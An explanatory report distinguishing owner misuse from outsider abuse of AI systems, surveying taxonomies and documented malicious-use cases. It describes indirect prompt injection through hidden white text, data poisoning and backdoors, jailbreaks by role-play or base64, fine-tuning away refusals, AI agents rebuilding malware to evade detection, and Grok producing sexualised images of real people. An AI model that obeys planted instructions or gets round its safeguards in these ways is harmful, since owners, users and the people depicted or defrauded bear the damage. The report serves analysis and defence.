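# Misuse and Abuse of AI Systems: Unintended Use by Owners, Manipulation by Outsiders, and Who Is Responsible for Safeguards

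## The people around an AI system and the two ways it can be turned to harm

People can do harm with an artificial intelligence (AI) system through misuse or abuse, even if the system has no defect. Misuse occurs when someone entitled to use the system uses it for a purpose its developer did not intend. Abuse occurs when an outsider deliberately manipulates the system, for instance by corrupting its training data or planting instructions in a document it will read. Other writers define both terms differently, and security engineers, policy analysts and lawyers draw the line between them in different places.

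Two invented cases show the contrast. In the first, a software company builds a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, for customer-service departments. It labels each incoming message "calm", "annoyed" or "likely to escalate" so that experienced staff can take the difficult ones. A telephone company buys the classifier. Some months later, its personnel department misuses it by running it on job applicants' cover letters and rejecting everyone whose letter it labels "likely to escalate".

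The other case is an example of abuse. A city's purchasing office uses a language model, a program that reads and writes text, to compare bids from building contractors. One contractor adds an instruction to its PDF, in white letters on a white page, to describe its bid as the strongest. The clerk can't see the instruction, but the model processes it with the rest of the bid and recommends that contractor in its summary.

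### Who can see and change what

The developer is the organisation that builds the system or model and states what it is for. Suppliers provide data or components for it, such as a collection of labelled messages or a ready-made model that the developer adapts. The owner has acquired the system or runs it, and decides what to use it for. Under the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*), a developer who puts a system on the market is a "provider" and a professional owner is a "deployer". A user uses the system with the owner's permission. An outsider has no authority over the system but can affect what it learns or reads.

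| Party | Normally sees | Can normally change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, the inside of the model, its own test results | The model, its built-in limits, the instructions that come with it |
| Supplier | Its own data or component, seldom the finished system | What it hands over |
| Owner | The task, the people affected, the records of use | The purpose, the list of permitted users, the documents and tools within the system's reach |
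| User | A request and the answer to it | The wording of the request |
| Outsider | Whatever is public | Text or images in places where the system learns or reads |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. Under ETSI's European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a firm that builds and runs a model is both a "developer" and a "system operator". The term "outsider" describes a person's position, whether or not they abuse the system. A job applicant who sends an honest letter is an outsider because the classifier reads the letter.

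How much the developer can see after the sale depends on how it delivers the system. If it hosts the model on its own servers, every request passes through them, and the developer can keep records, refuse requests and close accounts. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it gives up most of that control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, nobody can recall such "open-weight" models, their safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run them where no one monitors their use. Even when the developer hosts the model, it may not see what customers do with the output. The software company might notice cover letters arriving at its servers, but it would not see the personnel department rejecting people because of the labels.

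### How a model learns, and what happens when it runs

Programmers do not write the classifier's rules by hand. They write a calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and let a training procedure set them from examples. Suppose the software company has 200,000 old customer messages, each with a label that a person chose. Training then goes roughly like this:

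1. The training program converts a message into numbers and feeds them through the model, which produces a score for each of the three labels. At the start the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are guesses.
2. The program compares the scores with the human label and computes an error, which is large when the right label received a low score.
3. It moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.
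4. It repeats this over all the messages, usually many times, and the developer then tests the result on messages it had held back.

In symbols, write f(x, w) for the model's output when the input is x and the weights are w. Training looks for the weights that make the total error over the labelled examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on as small as possible:

minimise over w: Σ L(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ)

Here L measures how far the output is from the label y. When the telephone company runs the classifier, the weights normally stay fixed and the computer computes f(x, w) for each new message x.

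The purpose is found in the developer's documents, the sales contract, and any checks somebody has built around the model, not in that formula. The weights hold a learned relation between wording and labels, so the calculation runs the same way on a cover letter as on a complaint about a phone bill.

A language model learns in the same way but in more stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards institute NIST, describes a typical sequence. The developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, mostly from the internet. The developer then adjusts the weights using sample answers and human ratings, partly to curb harmful output. In use, the model receives one long text containing the owner's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the system has fetched,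 and continues it.

### Four points of influence

Anyone who wants to change what an AI system does has to change either what it learned or what it is reading now. For systems that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues list four things an attacker might control, which are the training data, the model's parameters, the user's request, and outside content that the model takes in while it runs. Owners and users can also change a system's behavior through these four things. Hacking into a server does harm as well, but Vassilev and colleagues leave that to ordinary cybersecurity.

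Developers and their suppliers openly shape a model's weights by writing training examples, but outsiders can shape them too. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. No staff could read that much, and developers gather it from all over the web. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so a person who buys one of the listed domains may be able to replace the text there before a developer downloads it. This kind of deliberate corruption is called data poisoning. ETSI expects developers to discover it after training, if at all, so it requires them to record where public training data came from.

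A person with access to the parameters can change the model itself. Owners often do this for good reasons, such as training a bought model further on examples from their own trade, but they can also train away its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders generally reach the parameters by publishing a doctored model and waiting for developers to build on it. Vassilev and colleagues report research in which a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger) survived later training by the people who had adopted the model.

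The user's request is the most ordinary of the four points, and the one that developers try hardest to rank against other instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company gives different levels of authority to its own instructions, to those of developers who build products on its models, and to those of users. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher authority. But the model has learned this ranking, and learning it does not guarantee that the model will always follow it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

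The contractor exploited outside content. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old website flaw in which a visitor types a database command into a box meant for, say, a surname, and a badly built site carries it out. The clerk's request and the contractor's white line arrive in one stream of text, and the model has only its training to tell them apart. An attack through such a line is called an indirect prompt injection. A classifier takes no instructions, but an outsider can similarly manipulate it by altering the item it is judging. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that led vision systems to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

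### Intended purpose, misuse and abuse

The intended purpose of a system is the use that the developer designed and described, including its conditions and limits. The classifier's intended purpose might be to sort English messages from existing customers, with an employee reading each message before anyone acts on it. The conditions count as much as the task, so if the telephone company let the classifier close complaints that no employee had read, it would be going outside the intended purpose even if the classifier still sorted the right messages. This assumes that the developer has written the purpose down, so in its standard ETSI asks developers to document a system's intended scope and limitations and to make the document available to the organisations that run it.

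Misuse is use by an owner or user outside the intended purpose, whether careless or malicious. The head of personnel may sincerely believe that an irritable tone predicts a difficult employee, or may want a pretext for rejecting certain people. The motive matters a good deal for blame, but it is misuse either way. Misuse in this sense can also be harmless, as it would be if a radio station used the classifier to sort its fan mail.

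Abuse is deliberate manipulation of the system by an outsider, against the interests of its owner or users. A blogger whose honest mistakes end up in a training set has not committed abuse, because the blogger did not mean to corrupt the data. A tester whom the city hires to hide instructions in sample bids does manipulate the model deliberately, but this is not abuse either, because the tester acts in the owner's interest and with the owner's permission.

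Jailbreaking, in which a permitted user talks a chatbot past its restrictions, is the case most likely to cause confusion. Vassilev and colleagues treat this user as an attacker and call the aim "misuse enablement". Under the definitions here, jailbreaking is misuse, however skilful the technique, because the person has permission to use the system and is steering it towards something the developer ruled out. The same words would be abuse if they reached the model inside a stranger's document, without the user's knowledge and against the user's interests, because the person manipulating the system would then be an outsider.

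### Why the difference matters

In misuse, the system may work as designed. An engineer who examined the telephone company's classifier would find its weights intact and its accuracy on customer messages unchanged since the sale. But that accuracy is not evidence of how well it handles cover letters, which the developer never tested. The fault lies in the personnel department's decision to use it on them, and the evidence of that decision is in the company's records rather than in the model.

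When an outsider abuses a system, its owner may have done nothing unusual. The clerk opened the bids and asked the system to compare them, which is what the city bought it for. Finding the cause would mean examining the contractor's PDF or, in a poisoning case, a few documents among millions that the developer collected long before the city became a customer.

Misuse and abuse also call for different safeguards. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) makes a related point with the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which no longer matches if noise garbles the text. A checksum doesn't protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new one for the altered version. Protecting against deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.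 The paper distinguishes accidents from attacks by intention, so a malicious owner would count as an attacker. The distinction between misuse and abuse is a different one, but a safeguard against one may likewise not work against the other.

A warning in the manual that the classifier is unsuitable for recruitment might well stop a careless personnel manager, but it won't stop a contractor who has never seen the manual and has agreed to no terms. A filter that strips invisible text from incoming documents would help the city, so the city would want to keep it on. But an owner who intends misuse can often turn off a safeguard, so one meant to stop that owner has to run somewhere the owner doesn't control, such as the developer's servers.

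Misuse by owners and manipulation by outsiders also tend to harm different people. The telephone company's misuse hurts applicants, who had no say and may never learn that a classifier read their letters. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the victim of indirect prompt injection is in many cases the system's own user. The division isn't strict, since the city's taxpayers also lose if the wrong contractor builds the bridge.

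The owner who misused the system and the outsider who abused it both did wrong in the cases above, but others could also have prevented the harm. The software company could have foreseen that a business that bought its tool for judging customers' tone would eventually use it on other people. The language model's developer knew that a model can mistake hidden text for an instruction, and the city chose to let the model read files from strangers who stood to gain from its answer. The developer understands the model but rarely sees the decisions that people base on it, while the owner sees those decisions but usually cannot inspect the model. The user sees only the answer, and the outsider may be anonymous or abroad. Which of them should have to provide the safeguards, and who should pay when the safeguards fail?

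## How different fields define misuse and abuse

People who write about AI took the words "misuse" and "abuse" from older fields, where people had different concerns. Researchers who study pilots and plant operators worry that people trust machines too much, while security engineers worry that people attack them. Auditors and risk managers want a list short enough to work through. Each group defined the words to suit its own work, so the same act can be misuse in one document, abuse in another and missing from a third. The telephone company's classifier and the contractor's white text are fair tests of each definition because the facts of both cases are undisputed.

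### Operators, managers and computer criminals

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, the classic definitions come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper, *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse*. They define misuse as over-reliance on automation, as when an operator trusts a system so completely that they stop checking it. Disuse is the neglect of a useful system, commonly because it has given too many false alarms. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a task without due regard for how people will perform afterwards, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine cannot. Parasuraman and Riley add that this kind of abuse can lead operators to misuse or disuse automation.

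Under these definitions, the purchasing clerk misuses the model by accepting its summary without reading the bids. The telephone company's managers may have committed abuse if they imposed the classifier on their recruiters without considering how the recruiters would then judge applicants. The definitions don't cover the contractor, because none of them describes an outsider tampering with the machine.

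Over-reliance affects how much harm follows, but it is not in itself use outside the intended purpose. If the developer makes human checking a condition of use, however, an owner who acts on the system's labels without checking them has both relied on the system too much and misused it.

Computer security traditionally treated misuse as deliberate. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) reproduces a tree of computer misuse techniques that Neumann and Parker drew up in 1989. A later list by Neumann separated "wilful system misuse" from inadvertent mistakes in operating a computer. Scott and Yampolskiy object that the word "misuse" implies deliberate agency and so leaves out the many failures that come from oversight. They prefer to classify the human role in a failure as accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious, where a negligent failure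 is one that nobody foresaw but somebody could have.

That is a good objection to the older usage and a reason to let misuse include carelessness. But the four grades can't replace the distinction between misuse and abuse, because they measure only a person's state of mind and would give a malicious owner and a malicious outsider the same grade.

### AI as a tool and AI as a target

Blauth, Gstrein and Zwitter (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, came closer to the division between misuse and abuse. In their malicious use category, criminals employ an AI system as a tool, as in fake news and social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or secrets). Their malicious abuse category covers criminals exploiting the system's own weaknesses, including by attacking its integrity or trying to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

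The contractor is an abuser under this definition too. The personnel department falls outside the definition unless its motives were bad, because both halves require malice. A user who talks a chatbot past its restrictions is hard to classify, because they exploit a weakness in the system to use it as a tool. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, recognises a similar contrast but uses "malicious use" for both sides, whether the target is a user's vulnerabilities or those of an AI system.

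In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) use "misuse case" and "abuse case" interchangeably for any way that an adversary or an intended user could misuse a system, whether maliciously or accidentally. Their "adversary" can also be an intended user who does something harmful. They wrote the guidance to accompany NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and wanted development teams to list such cases in advance.

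Barrett and colleagues' reason is that one safeguard sometimes deals with both malice and accident. Their example is input validation, in which a program accepts only inputs that meet set criteria, and so rejects both typing errors and crafted attacks. They also ask the team to note, for each case on its list, whether the system is the target of an attack or a tool for attacking someone else.

This approach seems right for a team brainstorming before a launch, because a long list takes little effort and arguing about headings would waste time. It helps less after something has gone wrong, when people need to know who was responsible for preventing it. Input validation is also an example that favours this approach, whereas the checksum that Lin, Sun and Shroff describe catches accidental noise but gives no protection against forgery.

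### Intention and access

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint Microsoft and Harvard project, sorts failures by whether they are intentional. It lists eleven intentional failures, which an adversary causes by trying to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones, in which the system produces a formally correct but completely unsafe result. Microsoft used the taxonomy to change how its engineers check machine-learning products for threats before release.

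None of these entries fits the personnel department well. The closest is "distributional shift", in which engineers test a system in one kind of environment and it fails to adapt to another. That describes what happens to the classifier's accuracy when it receives cover letters, but not the decision to send them to it. The entries also don't cover a swindler who makes a fake photograph with a working image generator, because the generator has not failed.

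For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues also ask whether the attacker is misusing the system in a technological sense, meaning breaking its rules of access. They answer no for seven of the eleven attacks. For example, a person who poisons training data may need no special privileges and may send messages through the same channel as everyone else.

Siva Kumar and colleagues call one of the seven "reprogramming". In a hypothetical case, somebody sends a photo service's image classifier the picture puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups, then uses the answers to open spam accounts. This is a nearly pure case of misuse in this report's sense, since a customer has used a service for a purpose its developer never intended. Siva Kumar and colleagues say, somewhat tentatively, that the attacker is not misusing the system. Both descriptions are accurate, because the customer had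 permission to send pictures but not to send them for that purpose, and "misuse" can refer to a breach of either kind of permission.

### What NIST changed between 2023 and 2025

NIST's taxonomy of attacks has used both "misuse" and "abuse", and the meaning of each depends on the edition. In the 2023 edition, published in January 2024, Vassilev and colleagues listed four possible goals for attackers of generative AI. The first three were to make the system unavailable, to damage its integrity (so that it does its task badly and in the attacker's favour) and to extract private information. The fourth was "abuse", in which an attacker repurposes a system's intended use to achieve their own objectives.

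That definition covered users who bypassed safeguards to obtain propaganda or malware, and the edition defined a jailbreak as a direct prompt injection "for the purpose of model abuse". It also covered outsiders who hid instructions in a web page so that a chatbot would steer its users to a fraudulent site.

In the news release published at the same time, NIST defined abuse attacks much more narrowly, as inserting incorrect information into a source, such as a web page, that an AI then absorbs. It distinguished them from poisoning, which happens during training. Anyone who relies on the release will think that abuse always involved tampering with a source, but the edition itself never limited the word in that way.

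In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues replaced the goal "abuse" with "misuse enablement", which means deliberately getting round technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. The new category covers only part of what "abuse" covered.

| Act | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks a model past its safeguards | Abuse | Misuse enablement |
| Hidden text makes a model recommend a fraudulent website | Abuse | Integrity violation |
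| Hidden text makes a model summarise a source wrongly | Abuse and integrity violation | Integrity violation |
| An email tells a model to send the same instruction to other people | Abuse | Integrity violation |

The older arrangement was unsatisfactory because it listed the same trick, the wrong summaries, under two goals. In the 2025 edition, the chapter on indirect prompt injection lists availability, integrity and privacy as the goals and has no heading for abuse. The word "abuse" is still among the keywords at the front, but it was not a keyword in the 2023 edition, even though that edition had a whole category of abuse.

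The change brought NIST closer to the distinction between misuse by users and abuse by outsiders, even though it dropped one of the two terms. In this edition, NIST also states explicitly that the attacker in a direct prompting attack is the system's primary user, while an indirect prompt injection comes from a third party.

"Owner" in NIST's definition means whoever imposed the restrictions, and elsewhere Vassilev and colleagues attribute these defences to "a model developer or deployer". A company that buys a chatbot and uses prompts to get around the developer's restrictions is therefore not the owner in NIST's sense, although it is in the sense used here.

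The other difference is that "misuse enablement" refers to getting past a restriction, which a great deal of misuse does not involve. The personnel department did not circumvent anything, because its classifier had no technical restriction against cover letters and the manual contained, at most, a sentence against using it on them. Someone who asks an unrestricted model for a fraudulent email and gets one on the first attempt has not circumvented anything either. NIST has good reason to leave these people out, since its subject is attacks that exploit how machine learning works, but this means its category is not a definition of misuse in general.

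### Two recent taxonomies that cut across the line

Newer schemes have not settled the matter. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts AI threats into nine domains so that companies can estimate what each might cost them. Its "Misuse" domain covers using AI systems for unintended, unethical or malicious purposes. The domain includes deepfakes, jailbreaking, prompt injection and "shadow AI usage", which usually means employees using AI tools that their employer has not approved. Huwyler illustrates the domain with an external actor who carries out a prompt injection.

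The contractor's hidden instruction would thus count as misuse. Poisoning and adversarial inputs, such as an altered road sign that a vision system misreads, each have their own domain. The contractor and the person who alters the sign do much the same thing, since both are outsiders changing what a system reads, but their acts fall into different domains. Huwyler reports that misuse made up 61% of 133 recorded incidents, a figure that may therefore include outsiders' attacks as well as misuse by owners and users.

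Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work for an auditing company, mix the two in the other direction in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*. One of their ten top-level categories, "Security and Misuse", includes data poisoning. The next level down separates poisoning, under "AI-specific Attacks", from deliberate harmful use, under "Harmful Misuse".

Their top-level distinction is between intentional attacks and unintentional failures, because planning against an enemy and checking quality are different disciplines. The case of a well-meaning personnel department would therefore not belong under attacks. An irritable tone in a letter is a poor measure of whether a person can do a job, so an auditor might file the case under "Measurement Validity", a new group in the Reliability category for systems that don't measure what someone claims they measure.

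Galdon Clavell and colleagues split a risk in two when assessing it would take two different methods, and merge risks that auditors would always test together. This is a sensible rule for planning an audit, but readers who use the resulting headings to work out who should have prevented a particular harm will be misled.

### Four questions that sort a case

Most of these schemes rest on one good question and let it do all the work. Parasuraman and Riley ask who made the mistake. Siva Kumar and colleagues ask what the person intended and, in a separate column, whether they broke a rule of access. Blauth, Gstrein and Zwitter ask whether the AI was the tool or the target, and NIST's 2025 definition asks whose restrictions somebody got round. Asking four questions together gives a more stable result:

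1. Who acted: the developer, a supplier, the owner, a user or an outsider?
2. With what authority did they act?
3. Through which point of influence did they act: the training data, the model's parameters, the request, or outside content that the system reads?
4. Against whose wishes did they act?

The second question is the most useful for separating misuse from abuse. "Authority" here means permission to act at the point in question, whether or not the person followed the conditions. The third question shows where to look for evidence and where a safeguard would have to go. The fourth identifies who was wronged. A tester whom the city hires to hide instructions in sample bids wrongs no one, because the tester acts against nobody's wishes.

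| Case | Who acted, and with what authority | Point of influence | Against whose wishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier used on cover letters | The owner, with the right to run it | The request | The developer's | Misuse |
| White text in a bid | An outsider, with none | Outside content | The city's | Abuse |
| Photo service used to solve sign-up puzzles | A user, with permission to send pictures | The request | The photo service's | Misuse |
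| Messages that corrupted the chatbot Tay | Twitter users, with permission to chat but not to train | The training data | Microsoft's | Abuse |

Tay shows why authority and point of influence have to be considered together. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter and let it learn from its conversations. Scott and Yampolskiy note that it became racist within hours. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify the episode as poisoning and point out that an attacker only had to be a user of the platform. Users had permission to talk to Tay, so just coaxing a rude reply out of it would have been misuse. But they had no authority over what it learned. They were outsiders with respect to its training, so those who tried to corrupt it were committing abuse.

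Some of the boundaries these questions draw can seem artificial. Scott and Yampolskiy mention a Domino's Pizza app that people fooled into granting points with fake pictures of pizza. This was misuse if they were registered users of the app. The contractor's white text was abuse because the contractor was not a user of the city's model. Yet in both cases someone showed a machine something misleading for gain, and both call for a system that is harder to fool. The third question is meant to identify such similarities. The second question still matters to Domino's because it can close a user's account.

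### The user who defeats restrictions

The hardest case is an authorised user who tries to get around the system's restrictions. Suppose a subscriber asks a chatbot for an email that will trick pensioners into revealing their bank passwords, and the model refuses. It then writes the email after the subscriber asks it to play a character who never refuses, or puts the request in base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

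Vassilev and colleagues call this subscriber an attacker, which makes sense because they classify attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, not by whether the person has a contract with the developer. The subscriber has a goal (to defeat a defence) and the necessary access (the ability to send requests). Vassilev and colleagues also point out that the techniques for getting past restrictions are often the same whatever the person wants to do afterwards. Engineers can therefore study the role-playing trick without first deciding which uses are harmful.

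There are other reasons to use the word "attack". The same subscriber might use similar methods to extract the owner's confidential instructions from the model or, if the model can operate other software, to run commands on the owner's database, and it would be strange not to call that an attack. The same text can also arrive in a stranger's document, so knowing who typed it does little to help an engineer make the model resist it.

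The subscriber's act still counts as misuse under the four questions, because a user who had permission to send requests used one to act against the developer's wishes. The terms of service forbid jailbreaking, but breaking them does not make the subscriber an outsider, because anyone who misuses a system lacks permission for the particular thing they did. If breaking a condition were enough to turn a user into an outsider, almost every case of misuse would become abuse.

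The defences that Vassilev and colleagues recommend also support this. They suggest countering users who attack through their own requests by monitoring accounts, verifying identities and banning people whose intentions appear malicious. They suggest countering indirect injection by removing instructions from third parties' material, or by dividing the work among models with different permissions. A developer cannot ban an unknown person who attacks through a web page, because there is no account to close.

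The subscriber's misuse is also deliberate, unlike the careless personnel manager's, since people don't encode a refused request in base64 by accident. Some do it out of curiosity or because the model refused something harmless. They deserve less blame than the swindler, or none, but they have still deliberately broken the conditions of use.

The classification depends on the person's authority. A thief who logs in with somebody else's password has no permission to use the system, so the same trick becomes abuse. A company that downloads an open-weight model and trains away its tendency to refuse owns its copy. Vassilev and colleagues call this "fine-tuning circumvention" and treat it as an attack, but under the four questions it is misuse if it breaks the developer's release conditions.

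Sometimes a single harm involves both abuse and misuse, and each needs its own response. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning that plants a secret phrase in a model, where it works as a universal jailbreak for anyone who types it. The outsider who planted the phrase committed abuse, perhaps months before the model went on sale. A subscriber who learns the phrase and uses it to get the fraudulent email commits misuse. Banning the subscriber isn't enough, because others who know the phrase can still use it, and the subscriber could try another trick if only the phrase were removed.

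## Misuse: when owners and users go outside the intended purpose

Misuse takes three main forms. An owner may apply a system to a task or a group of people it was not built for, an owner may rely on its output more than the developer said was safe, or an owner or user may try to harm somebody with it. In each case, it matters how much the system's design encouraged the misuse, because a developer can change the design but has little control over its customers.

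### The right model on the wrong people

Suppose a developer builds a model that checks blood-test results and raises an alarm for signs of a disease. The developer designs it for a specialist clinic, where family doctors refer patients with suspicious symptoms and 20% of those patients have the disease. The model raises an alarm for 90% of people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 95% of people who don't (its specificity). An employer then buys the model and runs it on its whole workforce, of whom 1% have the disease.

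| Among 10,000 people | Clinic (20% ill) | Workforce (1% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms (90% of them) | 1,800 | 90 |
| People without the disease | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms (5% of them) | 400 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 82% | 15% |

The model treats a sick person, or a healthy one, exactly as it did before. But the workforce has so many healthy people that even a 5% error rate among them produces far more alarms than the few who are ill. In symbols, with sensitivity s, specificity c and a share p of people who are ill:

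share of alarms that are right = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

The model would match the clinic's 82% only if it raised no more than about 20 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy employees, which would take a specificity of 99.8%. The employer may not notice the problem, because overall accuracy rises slightly, from 94% for the clinic's patients to 95% for the employees. Accuracy is higher mostly because there are so many healthy employees whom the model correctly doesn't flag.

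Nobody attacked the model. The example also assumes that the 90% and 95% still hold among employees, which is generous because an early case without symptoms is probably harder to detect than one that has already worried a doctor. The telephone company that ran its customer-message classifier on cover letters was in a worse position, because nobody had established what a correct label for a cover letter would be.

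The design made the employer's mistake more likely if the program accepted anyone's results and showed the same red alarm in every setting. The developer could have the program ask how the patients were selected and show the expected share of false alarms beside each result.

The intended purpose of a general-purpose model is harder to define. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines for large models that could help with dangerous tasks, notes that people can apply such models in domains their developers never expressly considered. A chatbot has no equivalent of "patients referred by a family doctor", so its developer defines the intended purpose largely by listing prohibited uses.

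The guidelines cover deliberate misuse but not accidental harm. An expert report that the think tank CFG summarises in *We have no Science of safe AI* classes deployment in the wrong environment as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. Both approaches can miss the employer's mistake, because those who manage misuse risk look for people who intend harm, and an engineer looking for a malfunction would find a model that works.

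### Trusting the output too far

Even in the clinic, 400 of the 2,200 alarms are false. If the developer instructs doctors to confirm every alarm with a second test, a doctor who starts treatment on the alarm alone is misusing the model, even though the patient, disease and clinic all match its intended use.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) treat over-reliance on chatbots for legal and medical advice as a separate problem from misuse. They think studying the model itself makes sense in this case, and cite an investigation by the AI Democracy Projects in which most models often answered questions about an election incorrectly. A developer can measure an error rate before release and publish it, but that rate doesn't measure what people will do with the answers. A chatbot also usually states a false answer as confidently as a true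 one.

A design can also contradict the limits in its own manual. This problem has come up in American lawsuits over driver-assistance systems whose instructions told drivers to stay alert while the product's name or advertising suggested they could relax. An instruction to check everything becomes harder to follow as a system improves. About one in every five or six alarms the clinic's doctors see is false, which keeps them careful. If only one alarm in a thousand were false, most of the doctors would eventually stop ordering the second test, and a developer should expect that.

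### Deliberate harm: what developers have found

A developer that hosts its own model can see how people use it, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of the operations they have shut down. They often call these operations "abuse", but most of the people involved were registered users, so the term in this report is "misuse".

The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described ten cases, including a likely job scam run from Cambodia and comment spam apparently from the Philippines. In the October edition, OpenAI found that such groups were mostly adding AI to methods they already had, and that more of them were using several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described seven operations, of which four were covert influence campaigns and two were scams. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026)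 covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from fraud and propaganda to espionage and weapons development.

| Operation | Who ran it | What they used the model for | What gave them away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake dating agency for Indonesian men (OpenAI) | Scam workers, very likely in Cambodia | Advertisements, a flirtatious chatbot, translation, reports on each victim | A few gave their occupation as "scammer", one when asking for tax advice |
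| About 70 invented news sites (Anthropic) | An organisation with no known government direction | Articles for different regions | The sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia (Anthropic) | Operators linked to an Istanbul technology company | Profiles of voters, control of about 1,000 fake accounts | Anthropic's internal detection |
| Iranian propaganda (Anthropic) | People working in or for three state institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, invented personas | They named their employers in their chats |
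| False news for rural Bangladesh (Anthropic) | One person | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories | Anthropic's own investigations |

The hackers in Anthropic's cases were more capable. One group, which public reporting links to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. People stepped in mainly to refine the process.

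Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters collective stole data and demanded money not to publish it. They also stole one victim's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Their use of the key was not misuse, because they had stolen it.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They listed the techniques each person had used Claude for, and gave each person a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the person's intent and skill, the model's ability to help, and the actual or possible damage. The share who scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Most people (69%) wanted help preparing tools, usually malicious software. Only 54 of the 832 used the model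 to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

The number of techniques was a poor guide to danger. The one campaign with a score of 100, an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because its operators chose the targets and had an AI agent carry out most of the intrusion by itself.

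The increase in risk scores is suggestive, but it doesn't measure hacking in general. Guru and colleagues chose these accounts because they had enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Anthropic calls the cases in its September report the most notable ones, not typical misuse. The damage figures are also weak because much of the evidence comes from the criminals' own messages. OpenAI thinks the dating scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month but could not verify what the scammers wrote.

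The two companies also give different impressions of how much AI helped. OpenAI reports that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian front organisation in Latin America whose published research came largely from local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Anthropic concludes that hackers no longer need advanced skills to carry out sophisticated attacks. Both accounts may well be right, because propagandists could already get text cheaply and mostly lacked an audience, whereas hackers lacked skilled labour, which a model can partly replace.

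These products made the crimes easier, but there is little sign that their design encouraged them. The scammers used the same translation and writing abilities that everyone else uses. Four-fifths of the hackers in Guru and colleagues' study used Claude Code, a programming agent that can run commands itself, but as a group they were no riskier than those who used the ordinary chat window.

### Grok and the photographs

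In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. They sent short messages to Grok's account on X, which then posted the altered images in public. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million Grok images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

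Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that there were just over three million sexualised images, including those of men and children. It counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexual.

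The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the estimate rests on so few images, it could be off by about a fifth in either direction through chance alone. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) writes "at least" 23,000 in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, which is a little too firm, but even the low end would be an appalling number for eleven days.

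This was misuse by X's stated rules, since the company said in January that it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. But how a company builds and promotes a product also shows people what it is for. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. The editing feature was also new, so his posts may not explain all of the surge.

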